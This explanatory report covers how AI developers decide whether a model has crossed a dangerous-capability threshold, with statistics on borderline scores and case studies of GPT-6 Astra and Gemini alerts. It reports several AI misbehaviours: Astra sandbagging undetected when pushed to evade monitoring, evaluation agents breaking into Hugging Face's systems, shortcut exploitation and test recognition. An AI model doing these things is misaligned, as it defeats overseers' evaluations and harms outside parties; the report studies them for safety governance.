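# Resolving ambiguous results when an AI evaluation lands near its threshold

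## How a capability test triggers safety measures

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Such a test, or a set of them, is called a capability evaluation. Since 2023, a number of companies have published policies, or frameworks, that tie the results to safety measures in advance. Most of these policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, and describe the protections the company will put in place when a model reaches them. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, and nine of them used capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR.

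Capability thresholds are hardest to apply when a model is close to one. A threshold describes what someone could do with the model's help, or what the model could do alone, in the real world. A test measures something narrower, such as the share of a few dozen exercises that the model solves. Someone at the company has to judge what the test results imply about the model's real-world capabilities. The company then formally decides whether the model has reached the threshold. This decision is called the determination, and the safety measures follow from it rather than directly from the score.

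### One model, from test to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through all of these stages within four weeks in the summer of 2026.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first runs a set of automated tests on every covered model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI set beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, but the model may also have refused the task, lacked the right tools, or run out of computing time. To bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation, OpenAI commits to testing at the highest settings, with the best supporting software it has and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model.

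The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean laboratory studies or expert red-teaming (specialists trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model). The group bases its decision not only on scores but also on what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

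On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the higher of the two levels in OpenAI's framework, in cybersecurity. The framework does not list "cannot rule out" as an outcome, although its list is open-ended. OpenAI still paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and it began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. The framework gives some basis for these steps because it commits OpenAI to start on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal determination.

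OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that test material might have been in the training data. So it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and another that went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI determined that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

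OpenAI released the model two days later with a system card, the document in which a company reports its tests of a model and its safety decisions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the protections OpenAI added for internal use: encryption of saved copies of the model, stricter isolation, monitoring that pages a human who can stop the work, and alignment tests that a version must pass before staff may use it. For customers, OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

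For 25 days, OpenAI could not tell whether Astra had reached the Critical level, and it had to decide what its own staff could do with the model in the meantime. Many of the safeguards for the lower level, High, can wait until release, but Critical brings obligations during development.

### Three ladders and their current versions

OpenAI defines two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High means that a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Critical means an unprecedented kind of threat. The cybersecurity definitions, which matter for several later disputes, are as follows.

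- **High:** the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It may do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally ...".
- **Critical:** the model, equipped with tools, can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human stepping in. Alternatively, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

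These come from version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, which remains the latest published text. Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but it doesn't define that standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Astra reached it before an update was published, and OpenAI set out the safeguards for Astra in announcements and in the system card.

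OpenAI is updating its Preparedness Framework. On 18 August 2026, it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Axios called this a rewrite in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Six weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026, did not replace the Preparedness Framework; it explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European legal requirements.

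Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) work a little differently, because each level is a set of protections and reaching a capability threshold can trigger a higher one. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described ASL-2 as the baseline. ASL-2 included training models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and defending against opportunistic theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). ASL-3 protections have to hold against sophisticated non-state attackers. One threshold that required ASL-3 was CBRN-3, the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could stay at ASL-2 only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Because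 of this clause, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed it.

This was the ladder in 2025. In version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reorganised the policy, partly to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The main text now covers industry-wide recommendations, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Risk Reports with provision for external review. The safety levels have moved to an appendix called "Notes on ASLs". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since 8 July, so a reader checking a decision from 2025 needs version 2.2 rather than the current text.

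Google DeepMind's main threshold is the Critical Capability Level, which the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, defines as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along one of the paths the company has identified. The first biological and chemical level in version 3.0, for example, covered a model that gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", enough to add to the expected harm at severe scale. Version 3.1 introduced a lower level, the Tracked Capability Level, for risks that are significant but not severe. So far it exists for CBRN weapons and for machine-learning research and misalignment (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions). Google also sets alert thresholds, which are intended to give warning before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level.

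For misuse risks, Google requires safeguards on use only when it releases a model externally, whereas OpenAI requires them from development onwards for models at its Critical level. An ambiguous result on the same hacking test could therefore stop work at OpenAI but not affect it at Google until release.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

Chance is the simplest source of ambiguous results. Suppose a model would succeed at half of all tasks of a certain kind. On a test of 20 such tasks, the size of OpenAI's new V8 set, it will score from 30% to 70% in about 96% of runs, if the tasks are independent. A company that had set its threshold at 50% would learn very little from one run. This kind of ambiguity, a noisy score, is the only kind that more testing of the same sort reliably reduces.

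More testing of the same kind doesn't help when a test is saturated, meaning that models score too high for it to distinguish between them or rule anything out. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench showed that the model could do at least what the test required, but not where its ability stopped. Suspected contamination made even that lower bound less certain. OpenAI needed new vulnerabilities and human experts to learn more.

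Evidence can also conflict. A model might fall short of the threshold on an automated biology test, for example, while biologists who have worked with it think it would help a novice. The disagreement often comes from elicitation, because a team with better tools or more patience gets better results from the same model. The model might also be underperforming deliberately. OpenAI found that Astra could do this in an evaluation without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This isn't evidence that Astra underperforms on its own initiative, but it makes a low score harder to trust. The frameworks rely on judgement to resolve such conflicts, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

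People can agree on everything a model did in a test and still disagree about the rating, because the threshold wording can be read two ways. In OpenAI's entry for High cyber capability, one column requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The next column describes part of the risk as arising "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", an ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A test of hacking skill cannot settle whether every model rated High needs the safeguards or only one that also has this autonomy.

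Astra's rating also depended on someone judging how much evidence was enough. The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened critical systems, while the expert assessments OpenAI described involved one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. The conclusion may well be right, particularly as OpenAI presented these assessments as part of a larger investigation.

### What each kind of error costs

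A company can rate a model too high and restrict it needlessly. OpenAI's measures over the summer give an idea of the disruption this could cause, although OpenAI did later rate Astra Critical, and some of the measures responded to a separate security incident. The company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was on hold until 28 August. OpenAI estimated the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, meaning the compute used to run models rather than train them.

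Safety measures also burden users. OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, and Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem with the filters it introduced under ASL-3. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the limits on Astra also keep agencies and businesses from doing some of the work of fixing their own vulnerabilities, while AI-assisted attacks are increasing. This can leave their systems exposed for longer.

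The opposite error leaves a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. A company can later lift a needless restriction, as Anthropic reserved the right to do with Claude Opus 4, but it cannot undo a successful attack. That is the best argument for favouring the higher rating when a result is unclear, though it does not establish how strong that preference should be.

OpenAI made this second error weeks before Astra's rating. During a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym, agents running on another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Monitoring was not running on the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. OpenAI wrote that it had concentrated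 its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every test in which a model used tools. It later ran tests and concluded that the safeguards it was already using on its released products would have prevented the break-in.

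## Decision rules for a score close to the threshold

A company that prefers the higher rating when a result is unclear still has to decide how close to the threshold counts as unclear and how strong its preference should be. Statisticians have rules for both, but the rules can give different answers for the same score.

Suppose a company gives a model 100 hacking tasks, having decided in advance that solving 50% of them would signal a dangerous level of ability. The model solves 46. Assume for now that the tasks are independent and that they measure the ability the company is worried about.

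### Is 46% below 50%?

The simplest rule is to compare the score with the threshold, which puts the model below it. But the 100 tasks are only a sample of those the company could have set, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The company wants to know the model's true rate, which is the share it would solve of an unlimited supply of such tasks. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would score below 50% in about 46% of runs, and one with a true rate of 55% would still do so in about 13%.

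Manufacturers face the same problem because they often approve a production process if an index of its reliability, estimated from a sample of parts, reaches a set value. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing*, show that when the true reliability equals that value, the chance of approval is close to 50%. A manufacturer may therefore approve one process and reject an identical one because of which parts it happened to measure.

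A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in a score. For a score of 46% on 100 items, the standard error, which measures how much a score varies from sample to sample, is the square root of 0.46 × 0.54 / 100, or about 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 36% to 56%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. This one includes the 50% threshold, so the result doesn't settle whether the true rate is above or below it.

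The upper end of the interval matters most for a safety decision. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, points out that AI companies justify releasing models partly by citing upper bounds on the risk. If the true rate could be as high as 56%, a score of 46% doesn't give the company a bound below its threshold, and the company can't decide what to do next from the interval alone.

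### Guard bands

To account for this uncertainty, the company sets a guard band, a margin below the threshold, and treats any score within it as if the model had reached the threshold. To set the width, the company chooses how often it is willing to miss a model whose true rate is exactly 50%. If it accepts a 5% chance, the band extends 1.645 standard errors below the threshold, to about 42%. The multiplier is smaller than 1.96 because only a low score can cause a miss, so the whole 5% goes on one side. A score of 46% falls inside the band, so the company treats the model as above the threshold. It would treat the model as below the threshold only if the model had solved 41 tasks or fewer.

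This protection causes false alarms. A model with a true rate of 40%, well below the company's threshold, would still score 42% or more in about 38% of runs. A narrower band would reduce these false alarms but let through more models that are above the threshold.

A larger test reduces both errors. With about 420 tasks, the band would start at 46%, and the same score would be just enough to exclude 50%. Excluding 50% with the two-sided 95% interval would take about 600 tasks. A company planning a new test should use more tasks than this, because the new score will vary too. If the model's true rate is 46%, a 420-task test has only about an even chance of producing a score below the band. For an 80% chance, the company would need about 960 tasks.

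Guard bands come from measurement science. Jiang and Yang cite JCGM 106, a guide to deciding whether an item meets its specification when the measurement is uncertain. It describes how to adjust the acceptance limits to control the risks of accepting a bad item and rejecting a good one. They also cite ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for testing laboratories, which emphasises uncertainty in compliance decisions.

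Guard bands suit AI evaluations less well than laboratory measurements, even though the arithmetic is the same. A laboratory can check its scales against a reference weight, but no AI company has a reference model whose real-world danger it knows. A guard band around a test score therefore accounts for chance variation in the score, but doesn't show whether 50% was the right threshold.

### Weighing the two errors by cost

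The 5% in the example is only a convention. A company can instead derive the cut-off from what each error would cost.

If the company treats the model as above the threshold, it risks a false alarm, which happens if the model is actually below. If it treats the model as below, it risks a miss. Multiplying each cost by its probability shows that treating the model as above is cheaper on average when:

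P(above) > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

Here P(above) is the probability, given the test result, that the true rate is above 50%, and C is cost. Jiang and Yang give the same rule for factories, but with the directions reversed, because there high capability is good and a miss means approving a process that falls short.

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. To calculate P(above), the company also needs a prior, meaning its belief before the test. A flat prior, which treats every true rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, gives a P(above) of about 21% for 46 successes in 100 tasks. This is more than 10%, so the company should treat the model as above the threshold. The answer would change only if a miss were less than about 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

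By the same calculation, a 5% guard band is right under a flat prior if a miss is about 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A company that adopts this band has in effect accepted roughly that ratio, even if no one there has discussed it.

Nobody can estimate the ratio well. OpenAI could estimate the computing cost of its extra monitoring, but the harm from a miss depends on how likely an attack is without the safeguards and how bad it would be. The decision is not very sensitive to the ratio, however. If the ratio rose more than a hundredfold, from 9:1 to 1,000:1, the lowest score the company would treat as above the threshold would fall only from 44% to 35%.

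The prior can matter more for a score like 46%. Suppose that before the test one reviewer thought there was an 80% chance the model was above the threshold, perhaps because its predecessor had come close, while another thought the chance was 20%. If each reviewer treats all rates on the same side of 50% as equally likely, the score lowers the first reviewer's estimate to about 52% and the second's to about 6%. With a cut-off of 10%, they would reach opposite decisions even though they agree about the score and how bad each kind of error would be. Recording the prior before the test would at least prevent anyone from choosing it to suit the result.

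### When several tests disagree

Companies usually run several tests for each kind of danger, so they also need a way to combine the results. Suppose there are five independent tests. Each gives a false alarm for 5% of models that are below the threshold, and each catches 80% of models that are above it. The rule for combining them makes a large difference:

| Tests needed to treat the model as above | False alarms | Misses |
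|---|---|---|
| Any one | 23% | 0.03% |
| At least two | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| At least three | 0.1% | 6% |
| All five | almost none | 67% |

If one positive test is enough to flag a model, a model below the threshold avoids a false alarm on all five tests only 77% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself five times). If all five tests must be positive, a model above the threshold is flagged only 33% of the time.

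The figures that make requiring two tests look like a good compromise assume that the tests are independent, but tests of the same model often share software, prompts and testers. If the model refuses to help with hacking, for example, all its hacking scores will probably be too low. In the extreme case where the five tests always agree, they provide no more information than one test, and every rule gives 5% false alarms and 20% misses.

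The wording of the capability threshold can also favour one rule over another. The two parts of OpenAI's definition of High in cybersecurity are joined by "or", so if one test covers each part, a clear pass on either should be enough to meet the definition. The choice is harder in biology, where OpenAI tests whether models can provide sensitive information about five stages of creating a biological threat, from ideation to release. Someone making a weapon has to get through every stage, which seems to favour an "all" rule, but a model that helps with a single stage could still be dangerous if its user couldn't manage that stage alone.

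OpenAI combines test results by overall judgement. It aims for tests with "high precision and high recall", meaning that most alarms are correct and that the tests catch most models above the threshold, but it sets no target for either. When the automated tests stay below their indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group "may conclude" that the model lacks the capability. The framework doesn't specify how many tests must cross their thresholds for the group to conclude that the model has it. It also doesn't set a numerical tie-break, such as a guard band or a cost ratio, for a score like 46%.

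In 2025, Anthropic required that a model be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This worked like a guard band, but the phrase doesn't specify a width. Google DeepMind places its alert thresholds below the dangerous level as a buffer. Numerical margins are scarce partly because companies generally describe the capabilities in words. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives the example "the ability to help individuals or groups". A company would have to translate such a phrase into a score before it could put a margin around it.

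Organisations that follow established risk management set their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before they analyse a particular risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often diverge from established frameworks. Judgement has an advantage over a fixed formula because reviewers can notice that five low scores share one cause. But it also gives them more freedom to reach the conclusion they prefer. A company could limit that freedom by fixing a numerical rule in advance and requiring reviewers to explain any departure from it.

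### Errors that more tasks do not cure

All these calculations account only for chance differences between the score and the true rate. A larger test doesn't reduce systematic error, which pushes every result in the same direction. If the model solved 46% of 10,000 tasks, the 95% interval would extend only about one point each way, but the result would still mislead the company if the model could have solved 55% with better tools.

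Weak elicitation has this effect. It is plausible that better software would let the model solve five of the 54 tasks it failed, which would raise its score to 51% and more than close the four-point gap in the example.

A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's version 2 framework calls for a way of testing that overcomes this problem, or else "a conservative upper bound of the model's non-sandbagged evaluation results". It gives no formula for the bound, but a company could count every suspicious failure as a success. If the model seemed to give up on purpose on eight tasks, the company would use 54% instead of 46%. The upper end of the confidence interval isn't a suitable bound, because the interval assumes that the model was trying throughout.

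Leaked answers raise the score. Suppose ten of the tasks had appeared in the training data and the model solved all ten. It solved 36 of the other 90, or 40%. For a 90-task test, a 5% guard band starts at about 41%, so the company would now place the model below the threshold. This correction works only if the company can tell which answers leaked. OpenAI had suspicions about ExploitBench, so it built a new set of tasks instead.

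Treating related tasks as independent makes the interval too narrow. Suppose the 100 tasks come from 20 software programs, five from each, and a model that solves one task in a program is likely to solve the others. If the correlation within each program is 0.5, the 100 tasks carry about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 29% to 63%. To narrow it much, the company needs tasks from more programs, because even an unlimited number from the same 20 would be worth only 40 independent tasks.

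The most basic systematic error is measuring the wrong thing. A model might solve isolated exercises but fail to carry out a real attack, or do poorly on the exercises and still be very useful to an attacker who can do what the model can't. Companies can measure the real danger more closely with what the Frontier Model Forum calls threat simulation assessments. In one version, novices attempt a simulation of the main steps towards a biological weapon, some with a model and some without, and researchers compare their success rates.

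This is much closer to what a capability threshold describes, but harder to measure precisely. With 50 people in each group and success rates around 50%, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 20 percentage points each way. Recruiting several hundred more novices would take far longer than running several hundred more automated tasks. A company may therefore have to choose between a noisy measure of the danger and a precise measure of something only loosely related to it.

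### Perplexity as a precise measure

OpenAI and Anthropic debated an extreme case of this choice in late 2026. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Researchers take the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, or loss. A lower loss means better prediction.

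Perplexity avoids much of the noise in a test of 100 tasks because every token counts as an observation and the model gets partial credit for a near miss. It also puts models on a continuous scale that saturates more slowly than a set of exercises. Pachocki wanted it as a safety measure because he thought surprising new abilities mainly emerge as models get better at prediction.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 but did not know what they would be. Under the central proposal, developers would agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross them until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

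Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but objected to using it as the basis for a limit. Developers measure loss after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text, so it doesn't reflect the skills the model later gains from reinforcement learning, such as coding and solving scientific problems.

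Models with similar loss can differ widely in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149 for them and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Loss can also rank models in the wrong order. According to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Kaplan pointed out that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 for capability. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and measuring either model's loss more precisely wouldn't have changed that.

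OpenAI's own graph supports the objection. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though OpenAI's models improved greatly in the almost three years between them. The post also questions how precise the measurements are, since OpenAI acknowledged that its set of unseen text was small. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement, although the post's author doubted this.

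Comparing models from different companies adds another error. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim points out, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 130, but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 180. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.72, so the second model looks much closer to a limit of 0.7 only because it splits the text into more tokens. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion.

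Kaplan's other two objections are about how companies would respond to a limit. They could change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of the first problem in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model trained never to output the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter. They expect an auditor to catch something so obvious, but think subtler changes might be hard to classify as cheating.

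They still support the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits. They think that a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset, and that the companies could amend the standard as problems appeared. They are less confident that a limit on pretraining would hold progress back for long, because existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

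The two companies disagree less than the exchange might suggest. Pachocki wanted other measurements alongside perplexity and, as Larsen and colleagues note, acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is detached from evaluations companies can act on. Kaplan would keep loss but also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 is a strong argument against relying on loss alone, but a weaker one against using a fall in loss as a signal to test a model more thoroughly.

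A limit on perplexity would also need its own rule for borderline results. Pachocki expects new capabilities in a window only 0.02 wide, so a small measurement error or a different choice of text could move a model into or out of it. Developers would have to agree on a guard band as well as a limit.

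## Warning levels set below the threshold

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to account for the chance that a company's next model will be much more capable than the one it has just tested, and that the company won't run the same tests on it for months. A guard band accounts only for error in the tested model's score.

### From early warning test to response plan

Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google carries out a "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version of the same model only if that version is materially more capable and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google checks for such improvements as versions finish a round of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training. It uses general benchmarks and sometimes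 a lighter set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Google may release a model to a small group of trusted testers without the full assessment.

The main part of the assessment is a set of early warning evaluations, which Google builds around specific threats and uses to judge how close the model is to each Critical Capability Level. Google tries to give the model the tools and computing time that users are likely to give it later.

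Google also sets an alert threshold for each critical level. This threshold can draw on expert opinion and other information as well as test scores. When a model reaches it, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and how much risk it poses, consulting internal and outside experts if needed, and then draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on the protections Google would use at the critical level, such as tighter security for the model's weights, training against misuse, and monitoring.

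The framework doesn't specify which protections an alert requires or how soon Google must apply them. Google doesn't have to supply a safety case, a reasoned argument that its protections have made the risk acceptable, until a model reaches the critical level. An alert therefore commits Google to investigate and plan, but lets Google decide how strong the response should be.

A model that reaches one of Google's Tracked Capability Levels could already contribute to significant harm, whereas a model at an alert threshold may soon be able to contribute to severe harm. Google sets alert thresholds only for critical levels, so a model approaching a tracked level doesn't set off an alert.

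### Room for the next model

When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its framework, it promised to run early warning evaluations often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains the "safety buffer" between the alert threshold and the critical level. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. This assumption is safe only if the buffer is wide enough to cover both measurement error and progress between rounds.

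In the earlier example of a 100-task test with a threshold of 50%, a guard band for chance variation started at about 42%. If models also improve by 10 percentage points between assessments, a model with a true rate of 40% today could have a successor at 50% before the next assessment. To have a 95% chance of flagging the 40% model, the company would need to set its alert at about 32%.

Adding tasks would shrink the part of this buffer that covers chance, but even a perfectly precise test would need an alert at 40%. Testing twice as often would shrink the part that covers model progress. If models improved by only 5 points between assessments, the alert on the 100-task test could rise to about 37%. Google's framework allows the company to test more often or adjust the alert threshold if progress is too fast for the buffer.

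Progress can be much faster than in this example. One of Google's cybersecurity tests includes 12 hard challenges, set at the level of an experienced professional. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the Gemini 2.5 models solved six of them and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. If the alert had been set at seven challenges and the critical level at nine, the company would have gone from no alert to a model above the critical level in one generation.

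### The Gemini alerts

Gemini models have set off alerts for cybersecurity and CBRN weapons. In both areas, the critical level is called Uplift Level 1. Uplift is the extra help an attacker gets from the model, compared with having no generative AI.

| Model and date of report | Area | Alert reached? | Main evidence | Critical level reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Cyber | Yes, as with 2.5 Pro before it | 4 of 12 hard challenges | No |
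| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | CBRN | Yes | Review by 15 experts | Undetermined at release, later no |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Cyber | Yes | 11 of 12 hard challenges, 0 of 13 new ones | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | CBRN | No, under a revised framework | Little uplift over web searches | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Cyber | Yes | More capable than 3 Pro in additional tests | No |

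Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the cyber alert, and Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, reached it too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that Deep Think solved all 13 medium challenges in one set of hacking exercises but only three of the 13 hard ones. On the separate test with 12 hard challenges, it solved four. The critical level at the time required a model to cut the cost of a high-impact attack at least tenfold. Google's cybersecurity experts reviewed the scores and records of individual attempts, and the company concluded that the model had not reached that level. Google added protections and began testing more often.

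In the November report, the Gemini 2.5 models are listed as solving six hard challenges rather than four. Scores on this test depend heavily on the number of attempts, because a challenge counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would solve a challenge about 10% of the time with 10 attempts and about 87% of the time with 200. Google used 50 attempts per hard challenge for Deep Think and between 10 and 200 per challenge for the later report. An alert threshold based on this kind of score needs to specify the number of attempts as well as the number of challenges.

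Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11 challenges it solved. The experts counted both as solved because they thought the model could probably have done them properly. The test was nearly saturated by then, and Google had prepared a harder set of 13 challenges that simulate whole attacks, in which the model might have to scout a network, exploit a flaw, explore further and then exploit another. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google DeepMind took these preliminary results as confirmation that the model was below the critical level. Outside testers found it faster than people at some well-defined tasks but weaker on hard ones.

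Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero out of 13 is good evidence that it could not reliably carry out such attacks alone, although a model able to solve one in five of them would still fail all 13 about 5% of the time. The score is weaker evidence about uplift, because an attacker could take over wherever the model got stuck, and a model that completed three of four stages would score the same as one that completed none. Google had described a similar problem in August, writing that its older hacking exercises couldn't rule out Uplift Level 1 because people might get significant help with phases of an attack that the exercises didn't cover. The new set covers more kinds of attack, but counting the stages completed would better measure how much help the model could give.

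Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Gemini 3 Pro and again reached the cyber alert level. Google DeepMind ran additional tests with and without Deep Think mode. At equal cost, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think, and it was no more capable even with a lot of computing time. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was still below the critical level, but the model card gives no cyber scores, so readers can't tell how far below.

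The CBRN alert depended more on expert judgement. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through scenarios in which an attacker with few resources tries to build and use a weapon. They estimated how much the model would raise the chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the attacker's chances without the model varied, but they thought the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google DeepMind named this assessment, together with the model's general capabilities, as the main reason for the alert. Interim results from outside testers were more mixed. Some answers were specific enough to act on, but others contained errors that only an expert would notice.

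Google couldn't rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level, so it released the model with extra protections and an internal safety case. By November, it had concluded from further analysis that the model was below that level. This case shows that Google allows for uncertainty at the critical level separately from the alert threshold. The alert threshold is mainly meant to leave time before a later model reaches the critical level, but Deep Think may already have reached that level when it triggered the alert.

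In the other areas, Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below the alert thresholds, even where it had improved a lot. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, it scored 1.27 on average, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. A score of 1 matches a human expert's reference solution, and the alert threshold was above 1.27. Setting the threshold that high is defensible because the tasks are much narrower than real research, but it means a model can beat the reference solution without triggering a warning.

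For Gemini 4, Google again assessed models against both critical and tracked levels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it finds that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. The report's section on CBRN weapons now covers whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. A model that did so could score below an alert threshold however wide the buffer was.

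### Moving the alert threshold

Under version 3.0 of the framework, from September 2025, if a model reached an alert threshold while still "quite distant" from the critical level, Google might add further assessments to show when stronger protections became necessary. Version 3.1 replaced this option with "updating the alert threshold" to keep the buffer at a suitable size, which Google can do if it judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still distant from the critical level. The wording doesn't specify a direction, but in this situation "updating" almost certainly means raising the threshold.

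There are good reasons to allow this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Deep Think, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro all reached the cyber alert threshold. An alert that every new flagship model sets off can't distinguish a model that solves four hard challenges from one that solves 11. A new alert based on the harder challenges would be more informative. The framework also describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than critical levels, so if a model reaches an alert threshold while still far from the critical level, Google probably set the alert too early.

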